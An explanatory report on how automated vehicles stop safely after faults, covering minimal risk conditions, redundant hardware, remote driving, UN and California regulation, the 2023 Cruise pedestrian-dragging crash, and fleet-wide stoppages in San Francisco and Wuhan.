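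The definitions also differ on how safe the stopped car must be. J3016 requires only a reduction in risk. Suppose driving on with failing steering carries a 1 in 100 chance of a serious crash, and stopping in the lane carries a 1 in 1,000 chance. Stopping is clearly right, and the stopped car meets J3016's definition. But if the highest acceptable risk is 1 in 100,000, the stopped car's risk is still 100 times too high, so Stolte and colleagues would not call its condition a *safe state*.

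Under their distinction, a manufacturer can't treat every successful stop as a safe outcome, but a car may still sometimes stop in a lane. In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) cite three criteria from earlier work for judging such stops: how often they happen, how risky the position is and how quickly someone resolves them. If the lane stop above happened once in 100,000 trips, it would add one serious crash per 100 million trips. A regulator might accept that figure for the whole service, although the people near each stopped car would still face the 1 in 1,000 risk.

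### A stopping path ready at every step

In their review of contingency planning, Zheng and colleagues turn the goal of a fail-safe stop into a mathematical condition. If *xₖ* is the car's state at time step *k*, and *σ* is the fault, there must be some finite step *K* such that

*xₖ* ∈ *X*_safe,*σ* for 0 ≤ *k* ≤ *K*, and *xₖ* ∈ *X*_MRC,*σ* for every *k* ≥ *K*.

The car must reach the target set *X*_MRC in finite time, stay there, and never leave the safe set on the way. An ordinary safety filter only has to keep the car in the safe set, so it could let the car drive on for hours. Both sets depend on the fault. With all sensors working, the target set might include the lane and the shoulder, but after the car loses its side sensors, it might include only the lane.

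Zheng and colleagues place the target set inside the safe set, so they assume that every minimal risk condition is safe, which Stolte and colleagues deny. If the car can stop only in a busy lane, and the designer has excluded busy lanes from the safe set, no strategy satisfies the formal condition, but the car must still do something. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that engineers rarely connect the formal condition with regulators' definitions.

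A planner cannot wait for a fault before looking for a stopping path, because there may be none left by then. Pek and Althoff, whose method the review describes, check during the drive that one always exists. With a planning step of half a second, such a method could work like this:

1. The car starts each step with a stopping path that it has already checked.
2. During the step, the planner works out the next half-second of driving and a new stopping path from the end of it.
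3. It checks that the new path avoids every place that other road users could reach in the meantime.
4. If the check succeeds in time, the car drives the next half-second. Otherwise it follows the stopping path it already has.

A car that starts with one checked path always has another to follow. At 25 metres per second, it travels 12.5 metres in half a second and needs 78 metres to stop, so it may continue at that speed for another half-second only if the next 91 metres or so are clear. If fog limits the sensors to 85 metres, the planner finds no new path at that speed, and the car starts braking while it still has enough room to stop.

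The check in step 3 usually assumes that other people obey the traffic rules, because a planner that allowed for every physically possible movement would rarely find a clear path. Zheng and colleagues warn that the stop could cause a collision when someone breaks those rules, for example if a driver is following too closely.

A fault can also make a path unsafe that was safe for a car without faults. If the planner assumes braking of 8 metres per second squared, it keeps only 39 metres free for braking, but after the power failure the car needs 78 metres. The planner should therefore check each path using the braking that would remain after a single failure, although this requires longer distances in normal driving. The backup computer also needs its own copy of the latest path, because the main computer may fail before it can send anything.

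The stored path matters most when the car loses all its external sensors. According to the review, Jonasson and colleagues tested a "blind safe stop" that uses only wheel speed and steering angle. The car can then estimate how far it has travelled and how much it has turned, but it cannot detect a person who steps onto the path. It should therefore stop quickly along the route it last checked rather than drive to a distant shoulder.

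### Duplicated brakes, steering, computers and power

Designers duplicate the parts a driverless car needs for stopping so that it can still brake and steer if it loses a power supply on the motorway. If one brake circuit fails, a second keeps half the braking. A second steering motor matters more than it does in an ordinary car, where the driver can still turn the wheel by hand. Zheng and colleagues cite Mercedes-Benz's DRIVE PILOT, a system that drives the car under limited conditions, as a production example with duplicated braking and steering. They also cite a planner that computes stopping paths for a car whose power steering has failed, allowing for the weaker steering force.

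Computers are harder to duplicate. If two disagree, a third is needed to settle the disagreement by majority vote, as with sensors, unless each computer can test itself and shut down when it finds an error. Both methods add switching logic that can also fail, and Zheng and colleagues find that research on planning algorithms tends to leave this out.

The backup power supply doesn't have to be large. If the brakes, steering, sensors and one computer together draw 2 kilowatts, a 24-second manoeuvre uses about 13 watt-hours, less than many laptop batteries hold. Waiting after the car has stopped can use more energy, since running hazard lights, cameras and radio at 100 watts for an hour takes 100 watt-hours. Without that energy, the car stands unlit and out of contact. The supply also has to take over without interruption, so that the computer doesn't restart while the car is moving.

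Identical spares can fail together, as identical sensors can. Kröger and Brettin cite experience in the nuclear industry, which has shown that adding more units of the same kind cannot make a vital safety system reliable enough. Nuclear plant operators therefore need emergency generators of different designs. Similarly, a car might need computers that run different software.

Redundancy adds cost and weight. Ferreira and Fallahi argue that the amount a car needs should depend on where it operates and what it must do after each fault. They modelled a car with 18 main components, including eight sensors, in six urban conditions such as fog, rain and night. If the car had to drive on after a sensor fault, it fell short of its sensing requirements in six cases. The worst shortfall was in measuring the relative speed of traffic ahead in fog after the radar had failed. The same hardware met the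 requirements when the car had to stop after a camera, lidar or radar failure.

Requiring the car to stop after any sensing fault also makes individual sensors less necessary. Removing sensors one at a time caused 292 further shortfalls under the original policy, but only 73 under this one. Even so, only the rear camera could simply be removed. Merging the functions of similar sensors, such as the front and rear lidars, gave more options, the best of which cut the lifetime cost by 5.5%.

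The principle is sound, but Ferreira and Fallahi make clear that their numbers are invented for a demonstration. Their cost model leaves out interrupted trips, towing and idle vehicles, so it underestimates the cost of stopping more often. Each additional stop also affects other road users, because it puts another stationary car in or beside traffic. The argument works best for a slow shuttle that can stop within 3 metres. A car on a motorway needs steering and all-round sensing to reach the shoulder, so a policy of stopping after every fault lets designers leave out less equipment there.

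### When a remote driver loses the connection

Some companies use people in a control room as a backup. In *remote assistance*, a person advises the automated driving system, which still does the driving. In *remote driving*, a person steers and brakes over a radio link, and the car may have no automated driving system.

Brettin and colleagues describe an automated car that reaches a construction site it was not designed to handle. A remote driver takes over, but the connection drops halfway through. The automated system can't be relied on to perform its usual manoeuvre because the car is outside its operational design domain. Nobody has defined what happens next. J3016 doesn't settle this, because it classifies stopping in the lane after a lost connection as a *failure mitigation strategy*, separate from achieving a minimal risk condition.

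No single braking rate is safe everywhere, which complicates the obvious fallback of braking in a straight line. For example, a remotely driven car might be travelling at 10 metres per second, with a human driver 10 metres behind who needs 1.5 seconds to react. If the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in about 6 metres, and the driver behind hits it at 32 km/h even if they brake just as hard. At 2 metres per second squared, the driver behind can stop in time, but the remotely driven car travels 25 metres before stopping, possibly towards construction workers. Several of the same researchers had earlier simulated straight-line braking on an urban road with a vehicle behind and concluded that it can be unsafe.

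Network operators can make dropouts rarer, but Brettin and colleagues consider it almost impossible to guarantee a reliable enough connection. They propose allowing remote driving only where the car can perform an adequate minimal risk manoeuvre by itself, using a system built for that purpose. The system needs to find a clear path with sensors and monitor the traffic behind, but it doesn't have to be able to drive through the construction site. A car might qualify for remote driving where it could pull into a marked bay every 50 metres, but might not in a narrow lane between barriers.

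This seems a better rule than choosing routes by signal strength, because the operator can infer little from a strong signal about where the car would end up if the signal vanished. It also means that, with a working fallback, a lost connection results in a delay for the passengers and perhaps for the traffic behind them. However, the rule requires most of an automated emergency system in vehicles that were attractive partly because a person could replace the automation.

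### What UN rules require

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car on motorway-like roads but may ask a human driver to take over. It came into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to United Nations (2020). If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car waits at least 10 seconds before starting a minimal risk manoeuvre, though it may start at once after a severe failure. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill in its lane, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. A car travelling at 25 metres per second covers 250 metres during a 10-second wait and another 78 metres while braking at that rate. The wait is useful because the car can alert an inattentive driver, so it has no benefit in a car without a driver.

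Driverless cars therefore needed rules of their own. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global ones on 24 June 2026, as The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported. They come in two versions because countries belong to two different treaties:

- The global technical regulation, which the tracking website GlobalAutoRegs lists as No. 26, is established, but it has no direct force. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator, explains that each country is expected to begin incorporating some or all of it into national law. A country that decides it cannot must explain why.
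- UN Regulation 185 lets countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It is still a draft in law. United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July 2026, and the regulation takes effect after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object.

Both versions use the term *mitigated risk condition*. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the rules distinguish systems with a "fallback user", who must resume driving when asked, from systems without one. A system with a fallback user must check that this person is ready before handing over control. If nobody is available or the person doesn't respond, the car must move to a mitigated risk condition automatically.

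The rules set out when a car must stop but let the manufacturer choose how and where. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance under which the car should end up stopped with its parking brake on, possibly with its hazard lights flashing. It could stop in its lane, stop on the shoulder, leave the highway or drive to the nearest parking space. This flexibility makes sense because the right choice depends on the fault and the road, but it also means that a manufacturer could meet the requirement with a lane stop that Stolte and colleagues would call unsafe.

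The reporting rules have a similar gap. Manufacturers must report when a car fails to reach a mitigated risk condition that it needed. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE pointed out in April 2026 that the text does not require a report when the car reaches that condition in an "unsafe location", a term the regulation doesn't define. A car that stops in the fast lane would therefore count as a success. Consumer Reports (2026) urged the US regulator to collect more data on crashes and other incidents, including whether the car had begun a minimal risk manoeuvre and whether a remote operator was involved. It also wants the regulator to collect the number of miles driven, which is needed to calculate how often such events happen.

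### Leaving the minimal risk condition

Most rules and research cover the car only until it stops. Kröger and Brettin look at what happens next for privately owned automated cars. They list nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre, from flash ice and a lost radio link to passengers interfering with the controls, and the right next step depends on the reason. For example, a car that stopped for heavy rain may be able to drive on when the rain ends, but waiting will not fix a failed power supply.

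*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, allows a car that has stopped because it could not continue to drive on only once its self-checks, a human operator or both have confirmed that the cause has gone. But the ISO standard always requires human involvement. In Germany and Switzerland, a remote operator checks the manoeuvre that the car proposes for rejoining traffic, and can accept it or choose another. If the car cannot move off by itself, Swiss rules allow only a driver on site to move it. Kröger and Brettin found no instructions for removing a car from the road if its fault persists.

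The operator can leave the car where it is, send it back into traffic, or let it drive slowly to a better place to stop. On a motorway shoulder, staying put often carries the least risk. If the car pulls straight out into a lane where traffic moves at 25 metres per second and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 12.5 seconds to match that speed, and the nearest car behind must start at least 156 metres back. If the fault has halved its acceleration, the gap must be 312 metres. Rejoining traffic can therefore require more of the damaged car than stopping did, including sensors that reach much further behind.

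The case for moving is stronger when the car has stopped in a motorway lane, but driving a damaged car to the shoulder is also dangerous. The connection could drop partway and leave the car across two lanes, or the fault could make it swerve into faster traffic. Drivers already steering around the stationary car may not expect it to move. The operator may have to judge all this through the damaged car's cameras, perhaps after hours of uneventful monitoring, and Kröger and Brettin think mistakes are likely. In October 2023, after a collision, a Cruise robotaxi wrongly tried to pull over without waiting for an operator.

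To test their reasoning, Kröger and Brettin worked through five causes in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight knowledgeable participants. In most cases, the car could stop as intended. In some, it would have kept driving in violation of traffic rules or outside its design limits, which suggests that someone outside the car may need to monitor it continuously. The exercise helped find gaps, but the sample is too small to show how common each outcome would be.

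They also propose that a car should not drive anywhere that a stop would be unacceptably dangerous and the operator could not make it safer. A car might then be barred from a motorway section without a shoulder, even if it can otherwise drive there. The proposal is close to Brettin and colleagues' rule for remote driving, and it would push manufacturers to consider stopping places before they approve a route. A fleet operator would also have to consider how many cars might need the same shoulder at once.

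## The Cruise crash of October 2023: a car that moved when it should have stayed still

A minimal risk manoeuvre can injure someone if the car's software is wrong about where a person is. This happened in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023. A hit-and-run driver in a Nissan struck a woman on a pedestrian crossing and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her for about 6 metres. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

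The most detailed account comes from an investigation that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise (2024) filed both with a California regulator. A commentary by Stanford CIS (2024) describes Exponent as a firm known for working with defendants and notes that the published annex is heavily redacted. The redactions cover most of the rules the car used to rate collisions, so outsiders cannot check those rules.

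### From the crossing to the final stop

The times below are counted from the moment the robotaxi hit the woman and come from Exponent's timeline. The first two speeds come from *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), in which Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, read them from Exponent's graphs.

| Time | Event | Speed of the robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The woman steps onto the crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal; both cars have a green light | 9 km/h |
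| −5.3 s | She leaves the robotaxi's lane and enters the Nissan's | 22 km/h |
| −4.7 s | She pauses there, with oncoming traffic ahead of her | 24 km/h |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h without braking | 28 km/h |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 m from the point of impact | 30 km/h |
| −0.25 s | The software commands braking and a slight turn to the right | 31 km/h |
| 0 s | The robotaxi's front bumper hits her | 30 km/h |
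| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
| 1.78 s | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over | Up to 12 km/h |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good | 0 |

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi had to start braking no later than 0.78 seconds before impact to avoid the pedestrian, which was exactly when she landed in its lane. Koopman argues that the car could have avoided her by reacting immediately, but that is true only if it needed no time at all to react.

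The Nissan hit the pedestrian in the next lane, in view of the robotaxi's cameras, 2.1 seconds before the robotaxi had to brake to avoid hitting her too. If its software had responded to that collision within two seconds, the robotaxi would have stopped short of her. Exponent's own figures don't fit its conclusion that the second collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the first. A human driver would probably have braked too late, because people typically take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night.

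The software tracked both the woman and the Nissan correctly, and 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, their predicted paths were consistent with a collision between them. But the software checked only whether either would cross the robotaxi's path, not whether they would hit each other. Koopman also criticises the robotaxi for speeding up while she was crossing its lane, since California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian on a crossing.

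### How the software chose to pull over

The software began to lose track of the woman within a second of the first crash, and last recognised her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the second. It braked because something was occupying the road ahead. After the impact, a part of the software called the collision detection subsystem chose the response. Exponent's account implies roughly these steps:

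1. The subsystem detected contact with the outside of the car.
2. It sorted the object into one of two groups: motor vehicles and other large objects, or people outside vehicles. Anything unrecognised went into the second group, so the subsystem was already treating the object as a person.
3. It looked up where the object had been just before contact. The lidar sensors could see little of the woman except a raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The subsystem therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.
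4. It rated the event as a side collision. A frontal collision would have led to an emergency stop, but this one led to a less severe response, a stop in the outermost lane.
5. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane. However, its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the position and drove on.

Exponent calls the side-collision error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. Cruise also says the map error was "not a leading cause". But if the steps above are right, the car would not have moved without both errors. With a correct map, it would already have been where the manoeuvre was meant to take it, and would probably have stayed there even after misclassifying the collision.

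Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so an ordinary fault detector would have found nothing before the car set off. Koopman classes the problem as a *functional insufficiency*, meaning the parts work as designed but the design cannot handle the situation.

### What finally stopped it

The woman's body resisted the car's movement, and the traction control system reacted 3.8 seconds after the impact. Two seconds later, the software detected that the left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. It treated this as a loss of driving ability and ordered an immediate stop, which took another three seconds. Without that order, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres, according to Quinn Emanuel.

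The mismatch between the wheels, like the residual in a fault detector, correctly showed that the car was not moving as commanded, but the software did not link this to the woman underneath. A wide-angle camera on the left side had her lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them.

### A wrong position and a wrong response

Better detection would have prevented the dragging, but pulling over would have been a poor response even to a real side collision. A person hit by the side of a car can fall next to its wheels. The software was treating the object as a person, yet it moved the car a twentieth of a second after stopping, without establishing where that person was. Pulling over also had almost no benefit, because the car was already in the lane nearest the kerb, with only a cycle lane beyond it.

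Koopman similarly argues that a car can increase the danger to someone by seeking a minimal risk condition, despite the name. He recommends that after a collision, a car should stay still until the position of everyone nearby is unambiguous, including anyone who might be underneath, and that it should also wait briefly for remote staff. He suggests that criticism of Cruise's cars for blocking streets may have encouraged its engineers to make them clear the lane quickly, though he has no direct evidence of the engineers' reasons.

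Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. According to notes from a later interview, one of them saw the woman on the bonnet and heard bumps. If the car had waited briefly before moving, staff would therefore have had the chance to keep it still.

Remote staff can also misjudge a crash. The same team described this one as a "minor collision", and Cruise's incident team initially rated it as one. Koopman found no sign that anyone working for Cruise called the emergency services; a bystander did. Asking an operator "may the car move?" is therefore too vague. The operator should have to say where the person is, and the car should stay where it is if they can't.

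Koopman worked from the two published reports, which he suspects present the events as favourably as possible for Cruise. His main recommendation doesn't depend on the redacted details, because Exponent itself says an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

### The recall and the repair

Cruise recalled the collision detection subsystem in 950 vehicles in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA on 2 November. The company said the defect could recur after a collision with a pedestrian lying on the ground in the car's path. With the updated software, the robotaxi would have remained stationary on 2 October.

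Cruise used past driving data and simulations to estimate that the problem could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles when the crash happened. The chance of at least one such collision in that distance would be 39% at the higher rate and 5% at the lower rate. One crash isn't enough to tell which rate is right, but it fits the higher rate better.

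Even the lower rate matters for a large fleet. By this estimate, 950 robotaxis that each drove 50,000 miles a year would have between one such collision every two years and about five a year.

The update addressed the immediate cause, but Cruise did not explain in the filing how the update works or whether a car would now need permission to move after hitting someone. Even if the software classified collisions better, it would still encounter cases that the developers had not foreseen.

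Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had a related failure in May 2025. A person on an electric scooter ran into a stopped robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The car then started to move, but did not touch the rider again. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that at speeds below half a metre per second, the software could lose track of a person lying in certain places next to the car. A separate system detected impacts and alerted remote staff, but the alert alone could not keep the car still. According to Carrier Management (2025), Zoox updated the software to improve tracking and prevent movement when someone is close.

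### When staying still is dangerous

A rule that cars must stay still after any collision would have prevented the dragging in San Francisco, but it would be dangerous in some other places. Suppose a car has stopped on a railway crossing after a collision, and a train is approaching at 30 metres per second. If the train driver starts braking 300 metres away at 1 metre per second squared, the train will reach the crossing about 13 seconds later, still travelling at 62 km/h, so the car has to leave the crossing if it can. Even if someone is trapped underneath, moving may do less harm than staying, since the train would probably hit them too.

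Whether the car should stay still is less clear in fast traffic. If a robotaxi has scraped another car on a motorway and everyone is still inside a vehicle, driving to the shoulder is usually safer than staying in the lane. If it has hit a person, staying still with its hazard lights on may also shield them from the traffic behind. Driving away would remove that protection, even if the car didn't touch them again.

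Fire can also make a stopped car dangerous or put it in the way of firefighters. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, braked hard and stopped. A remote worker then guided it as it reversed, according to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). There was no collision and nobody was hurt. A remote worker can therefore get a car moving again after it stops in a bad place, though this would be harder to do safely with someone lying nearby.

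One way to compare these cases is to let the car move only when

*p* × *H*_move < *H*_stay,

where *p* is the probability that someone is under the car or in its way, *H*_move is the harm of moving if they are, and *H*_stay is the expected harm of remaining. Suppose another minute in a city lane carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious injury, and driving over or dragging someone is almost certain to cause one. The car should then move only if the chance that someone is there is below 1 in 10,000. That is very hard to justify just after hitting a presumed person and losing track of them. On the railway crossing, staying is almost certain to cause serious injury, so the car should move despite considerable doubt.

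These numbers are only illustrative, and software that estimates *p* incorrectly will misapply the rule. A safer design would keep the car still by default and allow exceptions only for dangers it can detect independently, such as an approaching train.

### What a resilient response would have needed

A car's sensors usually cannot detect what is underneath it. In normal driving this doesn't matter, because the sensors detected that the road was empty before the car drove over it. After a collision, that earlier reading is no longer reliable, so the software should treat the space under the car as occupied until something shows that it is clear.

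The software also needed to track how uncertain it was about the woman's position. It had last recognised her 2.1 seconds before the car started moving again. If a person can move at up to 2 metres per second, she could have been anywhere within about 4 metres of her last known position, even before allowing for the car pushing her along. That area included the space under the car. Tan and colleagues' method for handling false sensor readings requires a command that is safe in every plausible state, which in this case, with no greater danger approaching, was to stay still.

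Other measurements could have cast doubt on the software's classification of the crash as a side collision. The anti-lock brakes reacted 0.23 seconds after the impact, when the left front wheel ran over her. Hard braking can trigger them too, so this alone would not prove that someone was underneath. But doubt about whether the way was clear was enough reason to keep the car still. Cameras or contact sensors under the car could provide a more direct check, unless dirt or crash damage disabled them.

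Finally, the car needed an explicit condition for moving again, like the one that ends a factory robot's protective stop. A robotaxi could lock its drive after any impact that might involve a person, and release it only when both its sensors and a person, either remote or at the scene, confirm that everyone is clear. It could then move at walking pace and stop at the first unexpected resistance. If the radio link failed, the lock would stay on unless the car detected a more urgent danger. The stopped car would block a lane, sometimes because of a false alarm.

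Rescuers may also need the car to stay still after they have found the person. When the robotaxi stopped, one of its tyres was resting on the woman's leg. Emergency responders reached Cruise's remote staff through the car about eight minutes after the crash and asked them to keep it in place until she was free.

### The regulatory outcome, and rules since

On 24 October 2023, the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) stopped Cruise's commercial driverless service in the state. The department found that the pullover had increased the risk of further injury and that the cars might be unable to respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians. A companion order (California DMV, 2023) also suspended driverless testing. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless cars across the country.

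Poor disclosure slowed the state's investigation. The department said the video Cruise showed it on 3 October ended at the first stop, and it received the rest only on 13 October. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video, but that connection problems had probably interfered. It also concluded that staff had not mentioned the dragging. According to CalMatters (2023), the department learned of the second movement from NHTSA. NHTSA had received the full video on 3 October, but Cruise's first two written crash reports to the agency left out the dragging. NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024 required Cruise to pay $1.5 million.

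NHTSA closed its defect investigation in January 2025, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations (*ODI Resume*, 2025). The repaired software therefore never had a long record on public roads by which to judge it.

California adopted new rules for automated vehicles on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). According to the legal site Inside Global Tech, an automated driving system must not pose an unreasonable risk of "accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury", and the DMV can revoke a permit on the same ground. The 2023 pullover did exacerbate an injury, but the rules do not define "unreasonable risk". The requirement sets an outcome and does not specify when a car may move after a collision.

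Companies in California must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. This would help rescuers who need a car to stay still or to move, but a call would be too slow to stop a car that sets off by itself within a fraction of a second.

In April 2026, the United Kingdom proposed guidance for the new UN rules under which automated vehicles should respond to instructions from people such as police officers. GlobalAutoRegs lists examples including "stop after collision" and "move out of way". In the United States, NHTSA aims to finalise national competency standards for automated vehicles before the current presidential term ends, according to Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*.

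## When many driverless cars stop at once: San Francisco and Wuhan

A driverless car that stays where it is after a fault or a collision usually blocks only one lane. If one event stops hundreds of cars in a city, they can block the roads that ambulances need, and there may not be enough people to move the cars. This happened in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan, China, three months later.

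### San Francisco: waiting for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm, as Waymo (2026) later told the state's regulator of passenger services, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC).

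A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes it also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and waits at the junction for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages.

They also worked for the first five hours of this one. The times below come from Waymo's filing and from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency submitted for itself and the emergency services.

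| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights go dark, and the cars cross without notable problems |
| 2:20 pm | A Waymo blocks the road at the burning substation, and firefighters have to move it |
| 3:00 pm | Waymo begins recalling cars because some of its own facilities have lost power |
| 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo on its route delays it by 40 minutes |
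| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for another fire, and a Waymo blocks one of their units |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the recall |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives its largest number of reports about stopped cars |

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes, unable to continue without outside help. Waymo points out that some of these stops had causes other than dark signals, such as congestion. Even if all of them had happened at dark signals, more than three-quarters of the crossings would have involved no long wait.

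Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). There were more than 1,500 stops in total. KQED and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, both give this as the number of stalled robotaxis, but one car could stop several times.

San Francisco identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymos blocked public transport, delaying one public transport vehicle by 41 minutes. The city believes the true number of incidents was much higher because its staff were too busy to record them all. It also acknowledges that the power failure itself caused delays, which it often cannot separate from those caused by the cars.

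The company's hotline for emergency services was overwhelmed too. The city's dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. They were also receiving about 40% more emergency calls than usual. The hotline had problems before the blackout. In June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without an effective response, and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

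Philip Koopman, who also analysed the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. This seems mostly right, because the cars waited as their designers intended. But making them wait at the junction instead of beside the road was also a software decision.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so cars there need less confirmation. At a hearing in March 2026, its representatives described more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. They did not say how many extra staff the company had hired.

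### How a backlog forms

Suppose, for example, that 30 requests for confirmation arrive every minute and the remote staff can clear 20. After an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one waits half an hour for an answer. If requests then drop to 10 a minute, the staff need another hour to clear the backlog. A company that suspends its service once the queue is long may therefore still have cars stopped in the road for some time afterwards. In San Francisco, reports of stopped cars were most frequent in the two hours after Waymo suspended service.

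A small increase in demand can start the backlog. With 19 requests a minute, the staff keep up and most waits are short. With 21, the queue grows by 60 an hour. This may be why the checks caused no notable problems for five hours and then failed quickly.

In a real fleet, the queue eventually stops growing because a waiting car sends no further requests. Suppose each of 900 cars sends one request for every 30 minutes of driving. When all are moving, they send 30 requests a minute. Once 300 are waiting, the other 600 send only 20 a minute, which the staff can clear. The queue then stays at 300 cars, and each waits 15 minutes. That is better than a queue of 600, but a third of the fleet is standing still at any moment. The waiting cars also hold up traffic, which can confuse other robotaxis and lead to more requests.

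### Wuhan: at least 100 cars and no published cause

On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped in traffic in Wuhan. At least 100 cars were affected, some of them on elevated roads, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal ifeng (凤凰网), gives a figure of 80 to 100 cars on main roads, including two of the city's ring roads.

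The police preliminarily attributed the stoppage to a system failure, and said that the passengers had got out safely and nobody was hurt. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reproduces their statement. The ifeng article also reports severe congestion and several collisions in which drivers hit the stopped cars from behind. 김's Korean newspaper article *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (2026) mentions such collisions too. These reports don't contradict the police statement, since the collisions may not have injured anyone. But a stationary car on an elevated road is probably more dangerous than one at a San Francisco junction, because the traffic behind it is faster and there may be nowhere to pull over.

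One passenger saw a message to stay belted in and expect help in about five minutes. Nobody had come after ten minutes, so the passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an agent within seconds and was allowed to leave through the door, which opened normally. Another passenger pressed the button several times, but the system ended each call. That passenger needed more than 20 phone calls to reach customer service, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). A passenger on an elevated road, where getting out would have meant stepping into traffic, was stuck for nearly two hours until the traffic police arrived.

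The cause is still unclear. The first ifeng article attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud computers, but gives no source. The agent who answered the emergency call mentioned a network fault, which is weak evidence because customer service staff may not have known the cause. FintecDaily cites industry insiders who thought an automatic safety check had probably stopped the cars. On 2 April, a Wuhan transport official promised that the authorities would publish their findings. By 5 September, Baidu had not disclosed the cause or what it had repaired.

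Outsiders can't tell whether the repair is adequate unless they know the cause. If the cars lost their connection but their own sensors and computers still worked, they should have been able to drive somewhere safer before stopping. If their driving software failed, they needed a separate system to move them to safety. A better network would help only if the cause was a lost connection.

Baidu suspended the whole Wuhan service on 1 April and resumed it in three outer districts around the beginning of August. FintecDaily describes these as quieter areas away from the busiest roads. Restarting there limits the harm another stoppage could do, whatever caused the last one.

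### Why duplicate parts do not prevent this

If each of 800 robotaxis is stopped by a fault 0.1% of the time, and the faults are unrelated, then on average fewer than one car is stopped at any moment. The chance that ten or more are stopped at once is about 1 in 70 million. Under these conditions, a city could reasonably accept cars that stop in their lane, since other drivers can go around one car and a single tow truck can remove it.

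The calculation fails when the cars share something that can break. All 800 may run the same software, use the same map and depend on the same remote staff. A failure in any of these can stop them all at once, just as a jammer can cut every radio link in a platoon. A second brake circuit or steering motor in each car doesn't prevent this, because the car's own parts may be working.

The harm can also grow faster than the number of stopped cars. If a car stops at one junction, other drivers can take a short detour, but that detour may be blocked if cars have also stopped at the next three junctions. The stopped cars also share a limited number of remote workers and tow trucks. Stopping may still be reasonable for each car given what its sensors detect, because they don't measure how many other cars have stopped.

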